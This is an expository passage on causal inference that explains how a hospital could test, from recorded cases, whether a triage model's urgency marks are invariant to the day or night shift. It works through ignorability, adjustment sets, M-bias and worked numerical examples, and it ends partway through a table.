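# Testing from observational data whether a predictor is invariant to a context variable

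## The question and the levels of invariance

A predictor is invariant to a context variable if changing the context would not change its predictions. Suppose a hospital's emergency department uses a trained model that reads a doctor's note about a patient and marks the case urgent or not urgent. The notes come from both the day and night shifts, and the hospital wants the mark to depend on the patient, not the shift. To test this, the hospital has records of past cases. Each record gives the shift, the note, the model's mark, and the patient's severity, which a nurse graded low or high on arrival.

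Comparing how often the model marks night notes and day notes urgent will not answer the question, because the shifts differ in two ways. One is the writing. In *Clinical Notes Reveal Physician Fatigue*, Hsu, Obermeyer and Tan (2023) used data from 129,228 visits to one emergency department to train a model to distinguish notes by doctors who had just worked a heavy week from notes by doctors who had just worked a light one. The model ranked a heavy-week note above a light-week note only about 60% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. Notes on patients who arrived between 1 and 6 a.m. also scored higher for fatigue, even after adjustment for the patient's complaint and demographics and for the individual doctor. A triage model that reads such notes could therefore respond to the shift even if the text contains no time stamp.

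The other difference is in the patients. If severe cases come in disproportionately at night, a model that responds only to severity will still mark more night notes as urgent. Hsu and colleagues had a similar concern that doctors at the end of a heavy week might get, or choose, easier patients. They checked the recorded characteristics and found that 10 of 154 presenting complaints differed in frequency at the 5% level, not many more than the roughly eight expected by chance. They acknowledge that they could not check characteristics that nobody recorded.

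The requirement comes from work on fairness. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) proposed that a predictor should give a person the same prediction it would have given if their race or sex had been different. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) reached the same condition from stress tests of text classifiers, in which a tester changes "tasty Mexican food" to "tasty Indian food" in a review and checks whether the predicted sentiment changes. *AI Alignment in Medical Imaging* (2025) applies the condition to medicine, using it to evaluate models that are already trained.

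### Equations and arrows

Probability theory can express that shift and wording are associated, but it has no notation for "the shift changes the wording". Pearl (2009), in *Causal inference in statistics*, treats this limit as the dividing line between statistics and causal analysis. A structural causal model can express such causal claims with a set of equations, one per variable. The right-hand side of each equation contains the variable's direct causes and its own noise term, which together produce the variable on the left. The noise terms are independent of each other. The triage case needs four equations.

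- S = N_S. Severity has no cause inside the model.
- C = g(S, N_C). The shift depends partly on severity, because people with mild complaints tend to wait for the morning.
- X = h(C, S, N_X). The note depends on the shift, on severity, and on everything else about the patient and the doctor, which N_X stands for.
- Ŷ = f(X). The mark depends on the note.

The causal graph leaves out the functions and the noise and shows only an arrow from each direct cause to its effect: S → C, S → X, C → X, X → Ŷ. The arrows never form a loop.

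The last equation belongs in the causal model even though f is a product of machine learning and not a mechanism in the hospital. *Learning Counterfactually Invariant Predictors* (Quinzan, Casolo and colleagues, 2022) explains why. During training, f depends on the data and the true labels, but once training ends, it is a fixed function of its inputs. Adding Ŷ therefore yields another valid structural causal model, in which the only arrows into Ŷ come from X. In the triage example, this means the shift can affect the mark only through the note. The true label Y, whether the patient really needed urgent care, has no arrow into Ŷ, so invariance is separate from accuracy, and a model that marks every case urgent is perfectly invariant but useless for triage.

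A path in the graph is any sequence of arrows linking two variables, whichever way the arrows point. *Elements of Causal Inference* (Peters, Janzing and Schölkopf, 2017) defines two ways a set of variables can block a path. A path is blocked if it passes through a variable in the set where its arrows do not meet head to head. It is also blocked if it passes through a variable where its arrows do meet head to head, and neither that variable nor anything downstream of it is in the set. If a set blocks every path between two variables, they are independent given that set.

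Two paths connect shift and mark. Along C → X → Ŷ, the shift influences the mark through the note. Along C ← S → X → Ŷ, severity affects both shift and mark, which creates a non-causal association between them. Comparing only patients of equal severity blocks this second path and leaves the causal one open. Conditioning on a head-to-head node, where two arrows meet, instead opens a path. The note is such a node in C → X ← S, so among notes with identical wording, shift and severity would be associated even if they were unrelated across the whole hospital.

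### Observing the shift and setting it

Observing C = night means selecting the night cases from the file, whereas setting C = night means replacing the equation for C with the constant "night" and leaving the other equations alone, which deletes the arrow S → C. The two can give quite different rates of urgent marks. Suppose that each shift sees half the patients, that 70% of night patients and 30% of day patients are severe, and that the model marks 80% of severe cases and 20% of mild ones urgent on either shift. The file will show urgent marks on 62% of night notes and 38% of day notes. But if the hospital sent every patient to the same shift, the model would mark 50% of them urgent, whether that shift was night or day.

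The potential prediction Ŷ(c) is the prediction that a case would have received if its context had been set to c. It equals f(X(c)), where X(c) = h(c, S, N_X) is the note that the same patient would have had on shift c, with the same severity S and noise N_X. Each patient has two potential predictions, Ŷ(day) and Ŷ(night), and the file contains the one that matches the actual shift. As Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025) explain in *Causal Inference*, no one observes both for the same case. The hospital can run f on any text, but it cannot compute the day prediction for last night's patient because it does not have the note that the day doctor would have written.

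The notation Ŷ(c) also assumes that the prediction for a patient depends on that patient's shift and not on anyone else's, a condition that Wang and colleagues list as "no interference". This is only approximately true in an emergency department. Hsu and colleagues found that fatigue scores rise with the number of patients a doctor has already seen on the shift, so moving one patient to the night could alter the notes of the next few. "Everyone on the night shift" therefore has to mean each patient seen under ordinary night conditions, not all of them arriving on the same night.

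### Four properties

**Conditional independence**, Ŷ ⊥ C | S, is a property of the file. For every mark y, every severity s and every pair of contexts c and c′,

P(Ŷ = y | C = c, S = s) = P(Ŷ = y | C = c′, S = s).

Among severe patients the model marks the same share of night and day notes urgent, and likewise among mild ones.

**Interventional invariance** concerns what would happen if someone set the shift. It comes in a marginal form and in a form conditional on S:

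P(Ŷ(c) = y) = P(Ŷ(c′) = y)

P(Ŷ(c) = y | S = s) = P(Ŷ(c′) = y | S = s)

Marginal invariance means that the model would mark the same share of all patients urgent whether the day shift or the night shift saw them all. Conditional invariance means that this holds among patients of each severity. Conditional invariance implies marginal invariance, because the overall share is an average of the shares at each severity. The converse can fail, because effects at different severities can cancel. Suppose half the patients are severe and the rest are mild, and moving from day to night raises the share marked urgent from 70% to 90% among severe patients and lowers it from 30% to 10% among mild ones. The model then marks 50% of all patients urgent on either shift, even though the shift changes the share by 20 percentage points at each severity.

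**Distributional counterfactual invariance** concerns cases whose context is already known. In the version of Fawkes and Evans (2023), in *Results on Counterfactual Invariance*, W stands for some set of observed features, and the condition is

P(Ŷ(c) = y | W = w, C = c) = P(Ŷ(c′) = y | W = w, C = c).

When W = S, this condition means that, of the severe patients the night shift saw, the model would have marked the same share urgent if the day shift had seen them. If W includes S, the condition implies the conditional form of interventional invariance, because one can average over the patients who came by day and those who came by night. The converse does not hold. For example, suppose half of the severe patients come on each shift, and the model would mark 80% of each group urgent on the group's own shift but 60% on the other. Setting the shift for all of them gives 70% either way, and the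 recorded share is 80% on both shifts, but each group's share would have been 60% on the other shift. This pattern can arise only if something unrecorded affects both which shift sees a patient and what the note says, which ignorability assumes is not the case.

**Almost-sure counterfactual invariance** is the condition of Veitch and colleagues, and it holds case by case:

P(Ŷ(c) = Ŷ(c′)) = 1 for all c and c′.

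Every patient would receive the same mark on either shift, so the flip rate is zero. A model can achieve this by using only features that the shift does not affect. *Causal Interventions for Fairness* (2018) interprets counterfactual fairness this way, requiring that the predictor not be a descendant of the attribute in the graph. Fawkes and Evans show that this condition is sufficient but not necessary. In a hospital version of their example, the night template adds exactly two words to every note, and the model marks a note urgent when its word count is even. The shift changes each note's word count but not whether it is even, so every mark stays the same.

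The three causal properties are thus ordered by strength, with almost-sure invariance the strongest. Conditional independence is a property of the data alone, and its relation to the other three depends on S. Fawkes and Evans prove that if S is a valid adjustment set, conditional independence given S follows from almost-sure invariance and from distributional invariance given any W that includes S. It does not follow from marginal interventional invariance. In the example where the effects cancel, the data would show a twenty-point gap at each severity.

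### Same distribution, every case flipped

The top rung is a long way above the others, and Fawkes and Evans show the distance with a one-line model. Code day as 0 and night as 1, let U be a fair coin that is independent of the shift, and let

Ŷ = C ⊕ U,

where ⊕ is exclusive-or: the result is 1 if the two inputs differ and 0 if they agree. For the triage model, imagine that each note carries a time stamp and a record number, that odd and even numbers are equally common on both shifts and at both severities, and that U is 1 when the number is odd. The model has somehow learned to mark odd-numbered notes urgent by day and even-numbered notes urgent by night.

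Then Ŷ(0) = U and Ŷ(1) = 1 − U. Each is a fair coin flip, so the model marks half the patients urgent on either shift, at both low and high severity. Conditional independence, distributional counterfactual invariance given severity, and both forms of interventional invariance all hold. But U and 1 − U are never equal, so changing the shift would reverse the model's prediction for every patient, which makes the flip rate 100%.

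The same arithmetic applies to an example that Wang and colleagues take from Peters, Janzing and Schölkopf. Someone offers you $10,000 for calling a coin toss correctly. You call heads and lose. As a policy, calling heads has the same expected payoff as calling tails, but given that you called heads and lost, calling tails would have won you $10,000.

In the hospital example, too, the strength of distributional invariance depends on what W includes. If W includes the record number, distributional invariance fails, because none of the odd-numbered night patients are marked urgent, but all of them would have been by day. According to Fawkes and Evans, distributional invariance reaches the strongest level of invariance when W includes the prediction itself. Among night patients whom the model marked urgent, the share marked urgent at night is 100% by definition. If the share by day must be the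 same, then all of these patients would have been marked urgent by day as well.

Conditioning on the model's full input has the same effect, because that input determines the output. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) gives the formula for counterfactual fairness as an equality between two probabilities, conditional on all of a person's features. Fawkes and Evans conclude that this is equivalent to the case-by-case condition of 2021, although the formula looks distributional. Quinzan and colleagues, by contrast, use the name "counterfactual invariance" for a distributional property that reduces to marginal interventional invariance when W is empty. Two papers can therefore use the same name for properties at the highest and lowest levels of invariance.

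### Which of these anyone can observe

Only conditional independence is defined entirely by observable quantities. The file contains Ŷ, C and S for every case, so with enough cases an auditor can estimate both sides of the equation.

Interventional invariance depends, for each shift, on the marks that the other shift's patients would have had under it. A hospital could measure both distributions of marks by assigning patients to shifts at random, but if it has only its file, it has to infer them, which requires ignorability and positivity.

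Only one side of distributional counterfactual invariance can be observed. The left-hand side is the rate of urgent marks in the file among cases with W = w and C = c, and the right-hand side is the rate the same cases would have had on the other shift. Authors disagree about how to classify the right-hand quantity. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) counts it as counterfactual because it combines an imagined context with an actual one. In *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy*, Wu and Wang (2026) classify quantities by whether they need the joint distribution of the potential outcomes, which makes this one interventional. Under either label, a randomised trial would reveal the quantity as long as W contains only facts settled before the shift began, such as severity on arrival. A trial no longer suffices once W includes the wording of the note, because nobody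 can send patients whose night notes came out a certain way through the day shift afresh. *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018) illustrates this obstacle with patients who have already taken a drug.

Even the trial cannot establish almost-sure invariance. Wu and Wang stress that randomisation gives the distributions of Ŷ(day) and Ŷ(night) but not how the two values pair up within patients. In the exclusive-or model, a perfect trial would find 50% by day and 50% by night. Veitch and colleagues therefore say that their condition cannot be checked on observed data. They derive the conditional independences that an invariant predictor must satisfy, and describe these as "in some sense the closest proxy" that such data allow.

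## What the conditional-independence test establishes

The hospital cannot observe invariance, but it can infer whether it holds by checking conditional independence in its file, provided three conditions are met: consistency, ignorability and positivity. Under these conditions, the model's marks are independent of shift at each severity if and only if the model is conditionally invariant. We assume for now that the file is large enough to make sampling error negligible.

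### The three conditions

**Consistency** means that the recorded prediction is the potential prediction for the context the case actually had:

if C = c, then Ŷ = Ŷ(c).

For a patient who came at night, the file therefore contains Ŷ(night). This always holds in the structural causal model, because substituting C = c into X = h(C, S, N_X) gives X(c), and f(X(c)) is Ŷ(c). It can fail in a real hospital. Stith, Rahmani and Cresswell (2026), in *Causal Foundation Models*, require that a treatment have no hidden versions with different effects, since otherwise the potential outcome is not well defined. For example, a staff doctor might type free text on weekday nights, while an agency doctor fills in a template on weekend nights. The mark this patient would have had at night may then have two possible values.

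**Ignorability** means that, given S, the context of a case is independent of its potential predictions:

Ŷ(c) ⊥ C | S for every c.

Ignorability requires that, among severe patients, those who came by day and those who came by night have the same share of urgent day marks Ŷ(day), and likewise for night marks. Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic (2022), in *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges with Causal Fairness*, explain the idea with a randomised trial, in which the untreated patients would on average have looked like the treated ones had they received the treatment. Random assignment ensures this, but hospital patients are not randomly assigned to day or night, so ignorability has to be argued for.

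This formula differs from the test, though the two are easy to confuse. The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) lists "conditional independence" as another name for ignorability. The test uses Ŷ, the mark a patient actually received, which can vary with the shift because the shift changes the note. Ignorability concerns Ŷ(c), the mark each patient would receive if the shift were fixed at c for everyone, so any association with C that remains at a given severity must come from differences between the patients. For example, a model that marks every night note urgent and no day note urgent satisfies ignorability, since Ŷ(night) is "urgent" for all patients and Ŷ(day) is "not urgent" for all patients. But it fails the test as badly as possible, because the shift alone determines the mark each patient actually receives.

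In the four-equation model of the hospital, ignorability follows from the independence of the noise terms. Given S, the potential mark f(h(c, S, N_X)) varies only with N_X, and the shift g(S, N_C) only with N_C. But anyone who writes down independent noise terms has already assumed ignorability, so the derivation is not evidence for it. Fawkes and colleagues criticise fairness research on these grounds, because its models with independent noise imply a property that one would normally expect only from a randomised trial. If an unrecorded factor affected both the shift and the note, N_C and N_X would be dependent and the derivation would fail.

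The derivation does not depend on f. If the potential notes are ignorable given severity, so that X(c) ⊥ C | S, then so are the marks of every model that reads only those notes. An auditor can therefore make the case for ignorability once, from knowledge of patients and shifts, and reuse it when the hospital replaces the model. The auditor cannot test ignorability from the file, because the file never contains the marks that night patients would have received by day. *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (Chernozhukov, Hansen and colleagues, 2024) calls the assumption "fundamentally untestable".

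A joint version requires the pair (Ŷ(day), Ŷ(night)) to be independent of C given S. The proofs below need only the version that takes each potential prediction separately. *A First Course in Causal Inference* calls the joint version "strong ignorability" and describes the difference between the two as mostly technical. Stith and colleagues use the same term to mean ignorability together with positivity.

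**Positivity** means that every context occurs at every value of S:

P(C = c | S = s) > 0 for every c and every s that occurs.

If no severe patient ever came by day, the file would contain no daytime rate of urgent marks for severe patients to compare with the night rate. Unlike ignorability, positivity involves only recorded variables, so the hospital can check it by counting notes.

### From recorded rates to potential ones

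The link between the file and the potential predictions takes two steps. For any context c, severity s and mark y:

1. P(Ŷ(c) = y | S = s) = P(Ŷ(c) = y | C = c, S = s), by ignorability.
2. P(Ŷ(c) = y | C = c, S = s) = P(Ŷ = y | C = c, S = s), by consistency.

Positivity ensures that the probabilities conditional on C = c and S = s exist. Step 1 replaces all patients of severity s with those who came on shift c, which is valid only if the two groups have the same distribution of Ŷ(c). Step 2 replaces the potential mark with the recorded one. Chernozhukov and colleagues prove the same result for averages, which applies here because the average of a mark coded 0 or 1 is the probability of a 1.

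These steps hold for any predictor, even one that responds strongly to the shift. They show that the urgent rate recorded for severe night patients is the rate the model would have produced if all severe patients had come at night. Conditional interventional invariance requires the potential rates P(Ŷ(c) = y | S = s) to be equal across contexts, and conditional independence requires the same of the recorded rates. Since the potential and recorded rates agree for each c, the two conditions are equivalent.

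The equivalence extends to distributional counterfactual invariance given S, which requires, for any two shifts c and c′:

P(Ŷ(c) = y | C = c, S = s) = P(Ŷ(c′) = y | C = c, S = s).

By consistency, the left-hand side is the recorded rate P(Ŷ = y | C = c, S = s). Two steps turn the right-hand side into a recorded rate as well:

1. P(Ŷ(c′) = y | C = c, S = s) = P(Ŷ(c′) = y | C = c′, S = s), by ignorability.
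2. P(Ŷ(c′) = y | C = c′, S = s) = P(Ŷ = y | C = c′, S = s), by consistency.

The condition therefore means that the recorded rates on shifts c and c′ are equal at severity s, which is conditional independence. This is Lemma A.3 of Fawkes and Evans, who present it as a special case in which the file determines the counterfactual distribution. They prove that if the conditioning set also includes something that the shift affects and the prediction depends on, such as the wording of the note, no further independence in the data implies distributional invariance.

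If the three conditions hold, passing the test establishes conditional invariance in both its interventional and distributional forms. It does not establish almost-sure invariance, as we saw with the exclusive-or model. Silva (2024) stresses this limit in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, replying to a 2023 paper that equated the two. Demographic parity requires predictions to have the same distribution in every group. Silva shows that even when ignorability holds, this guarantees only that the potential predictions have equal distributions.

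### A model that passes although its raw rates differ

Suppose the file contains 1,000 notes from each shift. Mild cases make up 80% of the day notes and 40% of the night notes. On both shifts, the model marks 20% of mild cases and 70% of severe cases as urgent.

| Severity | Day notes | Urgent by day | Night notes | Urgent by night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 800 | 160 (20%) | 400 | 80 (20%) |
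| High | 200 | 140 (70%) | 600 | 420 (70%) |
| All | 1,000 | 300 (30%) | 1,000 | 500 (50%) |

The raw rates differ by 20 percentage points because the night shift sees more severe patients, but the rates are identical at each severity level, so the model passes the test.

To estimate the rate the model would produce if every patient came on the same shift, the auditor averages the rates at each severity, weighting each by its share of all patients:

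P(Ŷ(c) = y) = Σ_s P(Ŷ = y | C = c, S = s) P(S = s).

This is the adjustment formula. Choo, Squires and colleagues (2024) derive it in *Probably approximately correct high-dimensional causal effect estimation given a valid adjustment set* by splitting P(Ŷ(c) = y) by the value of S and then applying ignorability and consistency, as in the two steps above. Of the 2,000 patients, 1,200 have mild cases and 800 have severe ones, so the weights are 60% and 40%. The adjusted rate is 0.6 × 20% + 0.4 × 70% = 40% for both shifts.

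Reweighting the individual notes gives the same answer. The Horvitz–Thompson method, which Chernozhukov and colleagues describe, weights each case by the inverse of the probability of its context given S. Two thirds of mild patients and a quarter of severe patients came by day, so each mild day note counts 1.5 times and each severe day note counts four times. The 160 mild and 140 severe urgent marks then become 240 and 560, for a total of 800 out of 2,000, or 40%. The night notes also give 800. The method needs positivity because a context with probability zero given S would require division by zero.

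A hospital might ask only how the model would have rated the patients its night shift has already seen if they had come by day. It would have marked 20% of the mild ones and 70% of the severe ones urgent. Since 40% of these patients were mild and 60% severe, the overall rate would have been 50%, the same as their recorded rate. According to Chernozhukov and colleagues, answering a one-sided question like this requires weaker conditions. Here, ignorability has to hold only for Ŷ(day), and day patients are needed only at the severities that the night shift sees.

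### Failing the test with equal adjusted rates

The test also rejects models whose effects cancel across severities, like the one described earlier. Keep the population shares at 60% mild and 40% severe, and suppose that the file shows these urgent rates:

| Severity | Share of patients | Urgent by day | Urgent by night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 60% | 20% | 30% |
| High | 40% | 70% | 55% |
| Adjusted rate | | 40% | 40% |

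The adjusted rate is 0.6 × 20% + 0.4 × 70% = 40% by day and 0.6 × 30% + 0.4 × 55% = 40% by night. Under the three conditions, marginal interventional invariance therefore holds. Conditional independence fails because the day and night rates differ at both severities, so under the same conditions conditional invariance fails too.

For every 1,000 patients, moving from day to night adds 60 urgent marks among mild patients and removes 60 among severe patients. The total number of urgent marks stays the same, but fewer go to the patients who most need attention. The hospital can compare the adjusted rates and accept this model if it cares only about workload, but it needs to compare the rates at each severity level if it cares about which patients get seen quickly.

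Marginal invariance can also fail when the patient mix changes. Suppose that severe cases rise from 40% to 50% of patients while the rates at each severity stay the same. The adjusted rates become 45% by day and 42.5% by night, so marginal invariance no longer holds, although neither the model nor the doctors' writing has changed. A model that is invariant at each severity would have equal adjusted rates under any mix of severities.

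### What one failed test refutes

Because no data can confirm almost-sure invariance, the most useful thing the test can do is refute it. Suppose that the model is almost surely invariant. At any severity s:

1. P(Ŷ = y | C = night, S = s) = P(Ŷ(night) = y | C = night, S = s), by consistency.
2. P(Ŷ(night) = y | C = night, S = s) = P(Ŷ(day) = y | C = night, S = s), because each patient's two potential marks are equal.
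3. P(Ŷ(day) = y | C = night, S = s) = P(Ŷ(day) = y | C = day, S = s), by ignorability.
4. P(Ŷ(day) = y | C = day, S = s) = P(Ŷ = y | C = day, S = s), by consistency.

The recorded rates on the two shifts must therefore be equal, and if they are not, the model is not almost surely invariant. Lemma 4.2 of Fawkes and Evans gives the same conclusion under a weaker premise, distributional invariance given a set W that contains S. If W consists of severity and age, for example, step 2 first holds for severe night patients of each age, and averaging over age shows that it holds for all severe night patients. Corollary 4.3 then gives the result for almost-sure invariance. Fawkes and Evans use it to recover all the conditional independences that Veitch and colleagues derived for invariant predictors.

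A failed test also gives a lower bound on the flip rate. In the cancelling example, the share of mild patients marked urgent differs by 10 percentage points between shifts, so at least 10% of mild patients would receive a different mark on the other shift. Among severe patients, the figure is at least 15%. Weighting these bounds by each group's share of the population shows that at least 12% of all patients have a mark that depends on the shift.

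The corollary applies to every valid adjustment set, so an auditor with several valid sets can run several tests, and failing any one refutes almost-sure invariance. The tests can disagree. Suppose that in the cancelling example half the patients at each severity come by day. Shift is then unrelated to severity, and ignorability holds even without adjustment. The raw rates are 40% on both shifts, so the model passes the unadjusted test, but it fails the test given severity.

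The same loss of detail can occur with the propensity score, the probability of a context given S. Chernozhukov and colleagues present Rosenbaum and Rubin's theorem that if ignorability and positivity hold given S, ignorability also holds given the propensity score alone. The auditor can then adjust for one number even when S contains hundreds of variables. But in the hospital just described, the probability of coming at night is 50% for everyone, so adjusting for it changes nothing and the cancelling effects go undetected.

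When nothing affects both context and prediction, the unadjusted test is enough to refute invariance. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) proves that, without such confounding, counterfactual fairness implies demographic parity in its admissions model, and concludes that a valid test of demographic parity is also a valid test of counterfactual fairness. With confounding, the implication fails. For example, a model that uses only severity, and reads it correctly from every note, never changes a mark because of the shift, but it could produce the raw rates of 30% and 50% in the first table. Silva likewise points out that counterfactual fairness does not imply demographic parity when the causal structure includes variables that precede the protected attribute.

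If ignorability is in doubt, a failed test may mean either that the model responds to the context or that S omits a relevant variable. Adding a variable to S can also make the comparison less accurate. *ConfoundingSHAP* (2026) gives an example in which a treatment has no effect on anyone and two binary variables influence both treatment and outcome. The unadjusted comparison correctly shows no difference because the biases cancel. Adjusting for either variable alone produces a spurious difference, and adjusting for both removes it. If severity were one of two such variables and the hospital had not recorded the other, the test conditional on severity would reject an invariant model that the unadjusted comparison would have passed.

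### Two meanings of a valid adjustment set

Fawkes and Evans, like Choo and colleagues, define a valid adjustment set as one for which the adjustment formula holds. But the proofs of Lemma 4.2 and Lemma A.3 begin by inferring from validity that Ŷ(c) ⊥ C | S, which is ignorability. Ignorability implies the formula, given consistency and positivity, but the formula can also hold in some hospitals where ignorability fails, because it constrains only an average over severities, and errors at different severities can cancel.

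Suppose every note, whoever writes it, records whether the patient came by ambulance, and the model marks those patients, and no others, as urgent. The shift does not affect how a patient arrives, so the flip rate is zero. Half the patients are mild cases and half are severe, and half of each group arrives during the day. Among mild patients, 10% of daytime arrivals and 30% of nighttime arrivals come by ambulance. Among severe patients, the figures are 70% for daytime and 50% for nighttime. The hospital's file records severity but not how patients arrived.

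The model marks 40% of all patients urgent, and it would do so on either shift. The adjustment formula also gives 40% for both shifts, averaging the rates at the two severity levels, which are 10% and 70% by day and 30% and 50% by night. Severity is therefore a valid adjustment set under the formula definition. But at each severity level, the rates in the file differ by 20 percentage points between shifts, so the test rejects the model even though changing a patient's shift would never change the mark. Ignorability fails because day and night patients of the same severity differ in how often they came by ambulance.

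Shpitser, VanderWeele and Robins (2012) reconcile the two definitions in *On the Validity of Covariate Adjustment for Estimating Causal Effects*. They prove that, for a given causal graph, the adjustment formula holds in every model with that graph if and only if ignorability holds in every such model. In the ambulance example, severity does not block the path between the shift and the note through the mode of arrival, so the formula holds only because the numbers happen to balance. If mild patients made up 60% of the population instead of half, with the same rates at each severity, the formula would give 34% by day and 38% by night, while the true figure would be 36% on either shift.

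The results of Fawkes and Evans are therefore sound if "valid" means valid for the graph, not just for one set of numbers. They use the term this way when they identify valid sets with the graphical criterion of Shpitser and colleagues. The distinction matters less to someone who wants only the overall share of urgent marks on each shift, because the formula gives that share whenever it holds, even if only by coincidence. But an auditor who tests independence at each severity needs ignorability at each severity.

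## Choosing the adjustment set

An auditor can use a causal graph to check whether an adjustment set is valid, but cannot check this from the data alone. Shpitser and colleagues give a graphical criterion for validity, which the auditor can apply in three steps.

1. List every path from C to Ŷ. A path is causal if all its arrows point from C towards Ŷ, and non-causal otherwise.
2. Leave out every variable that comes after C on a causal path, along with everything downstream of such a variable.
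3. From the variables that remain, choose a set that blocks every non-causal path.

In the triage graph, step 2 rules out the note, the mark, and anything computed from the note, such as its length. Severity remains, and it blocks the only non-causal path, C ← S → X → Ŷ, so severity alone is a valid adjustment set. If the shift and the note also depend on whether the patient came by ambulance, there is a second non-causal path that severity doesn't block, and the auditor needs to adjust for both severity and ambulance arrival.

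If a set meets the criterion, ignorability given that set holds in every structural causal model with that graph, and if the set fails it, the adjustment formula gives the wrong answer in at least one such model. *A Complete Generalized Adjustment Criterion* (2015) extends the criterion to other classes of graph, with the original as a special case.

Pearl's older back-door criterion is stricter, because it excludes everything the context affects, even variables with no bearing on the prediction. For instance, doctors may claim a taxi home more often after a night shift, but the claim has no influence on the note, so only the newer criterion allows the auditor to adjust for it. The difference matters little, because Shpitser and colleagues prove that a valid set stays valid when all the variables the context affects are removed. They also prove that if the recorded variables contain any valid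 set, then the recorded direct and indirect causes of C or Ŷ that are not on a causal path form one. An auditor with a trusted graph can start with that set, although a larger set makes it more likely that some of its values occur on only one shift.

All of this takes the graph as given. If the auditor forgets an arrow, the procedure will approve the wrong set without any warning.

### Conditioning on the input

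An auditor who wants to compare like with like might compare only notes with identical wording. No deterministic model can fail that test. For any wording x that occurs on shift c,

P(Ŷ = y | C = c, X = x) = 1 if f(x) = y, and 0 otherwise,

and the right-hand side does not depend on c.

Suppose that a certain abbreviation appears in 80% of night notes and 20% of day notes at either severity, and that the model marks a note urgent exactly when it contains the abbreviation. Moving all patients from day to night would raise the share marked urgent from 20% to 80%. But two notes with the same wording always get the same mark, so the model passes a test that compares notes with the same wording. If each shift writes half the notes and every wording occurs on both, the adjustment formula with the wording X in place of the severity S gives 50% for both shifts. Shpitser and colleagues prove the general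 result as part of their completeness proof. If the adjustment set includes a variable on the only causal path from the context to the outcome, the outcome is independent of the context given the set, and the formula gives the overall rate for every context.

The same proof applies if the auditor conditions on an embedding (a list of numbers that the model computes from the note) and the model bases its mark on that embedding alone. It also applies if the model adds random noise to its output, provided the noise is independent of the shift. A failed test given X would therefore show only that something other than the recorded note influences the mark, such as the hospital running a different version of the model at night.

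Conditioning on note length is a milder form of the mistake. If night notes are shorter and the model rarely marks short notes urgent, comparing notes of equal length removes the part of the effect that works through length.

De Bartolomeis, Kostin and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly robust identification of treatment effects from multiple environments*, call variables that spoil an adjustment set "bad controls". They cite Acharya and colleagues, who found that as many as two thirds of empirical political science papers claiming a causal effect had adjusted for such a variable by mistake. Researchers also condition on variables along the causal path deliberately, to isolate a direct effect, but that answers a different question. The true label needs separate treatment because its causal role differs between applications.

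### Conditioning on a common effect

Adjustment can still bias the test even if the set contains only facts settled before the shift began. Suppose a hospital sees 400 patients of equal severity. Half have a daytime job and, independently, half have a chronic illness. Patients with a daytime job come at night 80% of the time, and the others 20%. Everyone with a daytime job or a chronic illness has previously called the hospital's telephone advice line. Doctors on both shifts write down any chronic illness, and the model marks exactly the patients with a chronic illness urgent.

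The shift does not change any mark, and the raw rates are 50% on both shifts. But suppose that the auditor adjusts for calls to the advice line:

| | Night patients | Urgent at night | Day patients | Urgent by day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Called the line | 180 | 100 (56%) | 120 | 100 (83%) |
| Never called | 20 | 0 (0%) | 80 | 0 (0%) |

The gap among callers arises because a caller without a job must be ill, and callers without a job mostly come by day. In the graph, the path is C ← job → call ← illness → X → Ŷ. Both neighboring arrows point into the call, so the path is blocked until the auditor conditions on the call. Epidemiologists call the bias from this conditioning M-bias, after the shape of the graph.

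Ding and Miratrix (2014), in *To Adjust or Not to Adjust?*, describe a long dispute over this structure. Donald Rubin and Paul Rosenbaum recommend adjusting for all the variables that describe subjects before treatment, since more covariates usually make ignorability more plausible. Judea Pearl and others object that this advice ignores M-bias. To find out how large the bias gets, Ding and Miratrix work with linear models in which every variable has unit variance. Let a be the correlation between job and context, b between job and call, c between illness and call, and d between illness and prediction. If the context has no effect, the estimated effect after adjusting for the call is

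−abcd / (1 − (ab)²).

A product of four correlations is usually tiny. If all four are 0.2, the bias is −0.0016, and if all four are 0.3, it is about −0.008. The advice-line example produces a large gap only because its links are very strong.

The case for adjusting is stronger if the two hidden causes are correlated with each other, because the unadjusted comparison is then biased too. When they are correlated and a, b and c are all 0.2, the adjusted estimate has 71% of the bias of the unadjusted one. Ding and Miratrix conclude that adjusting is generally the better choice.

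That conclusion suits someone who wants a roughly correct estimate. The conditional-independence test, however, checks for exact equality, and with enough cases it will detect a trivial bias. With 60,000 cases, the standard error of a correlation near zero is about 0.004, so a bias of 0.008 is enough to reject many invariant models. The auditor should therefore look at the size of the gap as well as whether the test failed. The auditor can also use a rule by VanderWeele and Shpitser, which Ding and Miratrix discuss, and adjust for a variable if it causes the treatment, the outcome, or both. Calling the advice line causes neither the shift nor the mark, so the rule excludes it.

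### Leaving out a common cause

If a common cause of context and prediction is missing from S, the test can go wrong in either direction. A small example shows both errors. Let the context be a number, the hours the doctor has been on duty, rescaled to mean 0 and variance 1. Let U be how ill the patient is beyond what the file records, also with mean 0 and variance 1. C and U are jointly Gaussian with covariance 0.5, so sicker patients tend to arrive when the doctor has been working longer. Tired doctors write less, and the model gives each patient an urgency score of

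Ŷ = −0.5C + U.

The covariance between score and context is then

Cov(Ŷ, C) = −0.5 Var(C) + Cov(U, C) = −0.5 + 0.5 = 0.

Because Ŷ and C are jointly Gaussian with zero covariance, they are independent. The scores have the same distribution at every hour, so the model passes. This is a false pass, because Ŷ(c) = −0.5c + U, which means that raising C by one unit would lower every patient's score by half a unit.

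Now let Ŷ = U. The covariance with C is 0.5, so the model fails the test. This is a false alarm, because Ŷ(c) = U for every c and therefore no patient's score depends on the doctor's hours. In both cases Ŷ(c) contains U, which is associated with C, so ignorability fails. If the hospital recorded U and the auditor adjusted for it, the test would give the right answer both times.

False passes also occur with two shifts and a yes-or-no mark. Suppose the file does not record which severe patients are critical, and critical patients make up 40% of severe patients by day and 80% by night.

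| Severe patients | Marked urgent by day | Marked urgent by night |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | 90% | 72% |
| Not critical | 50% | 42% |
| All, as recorded | 66% | 66% |

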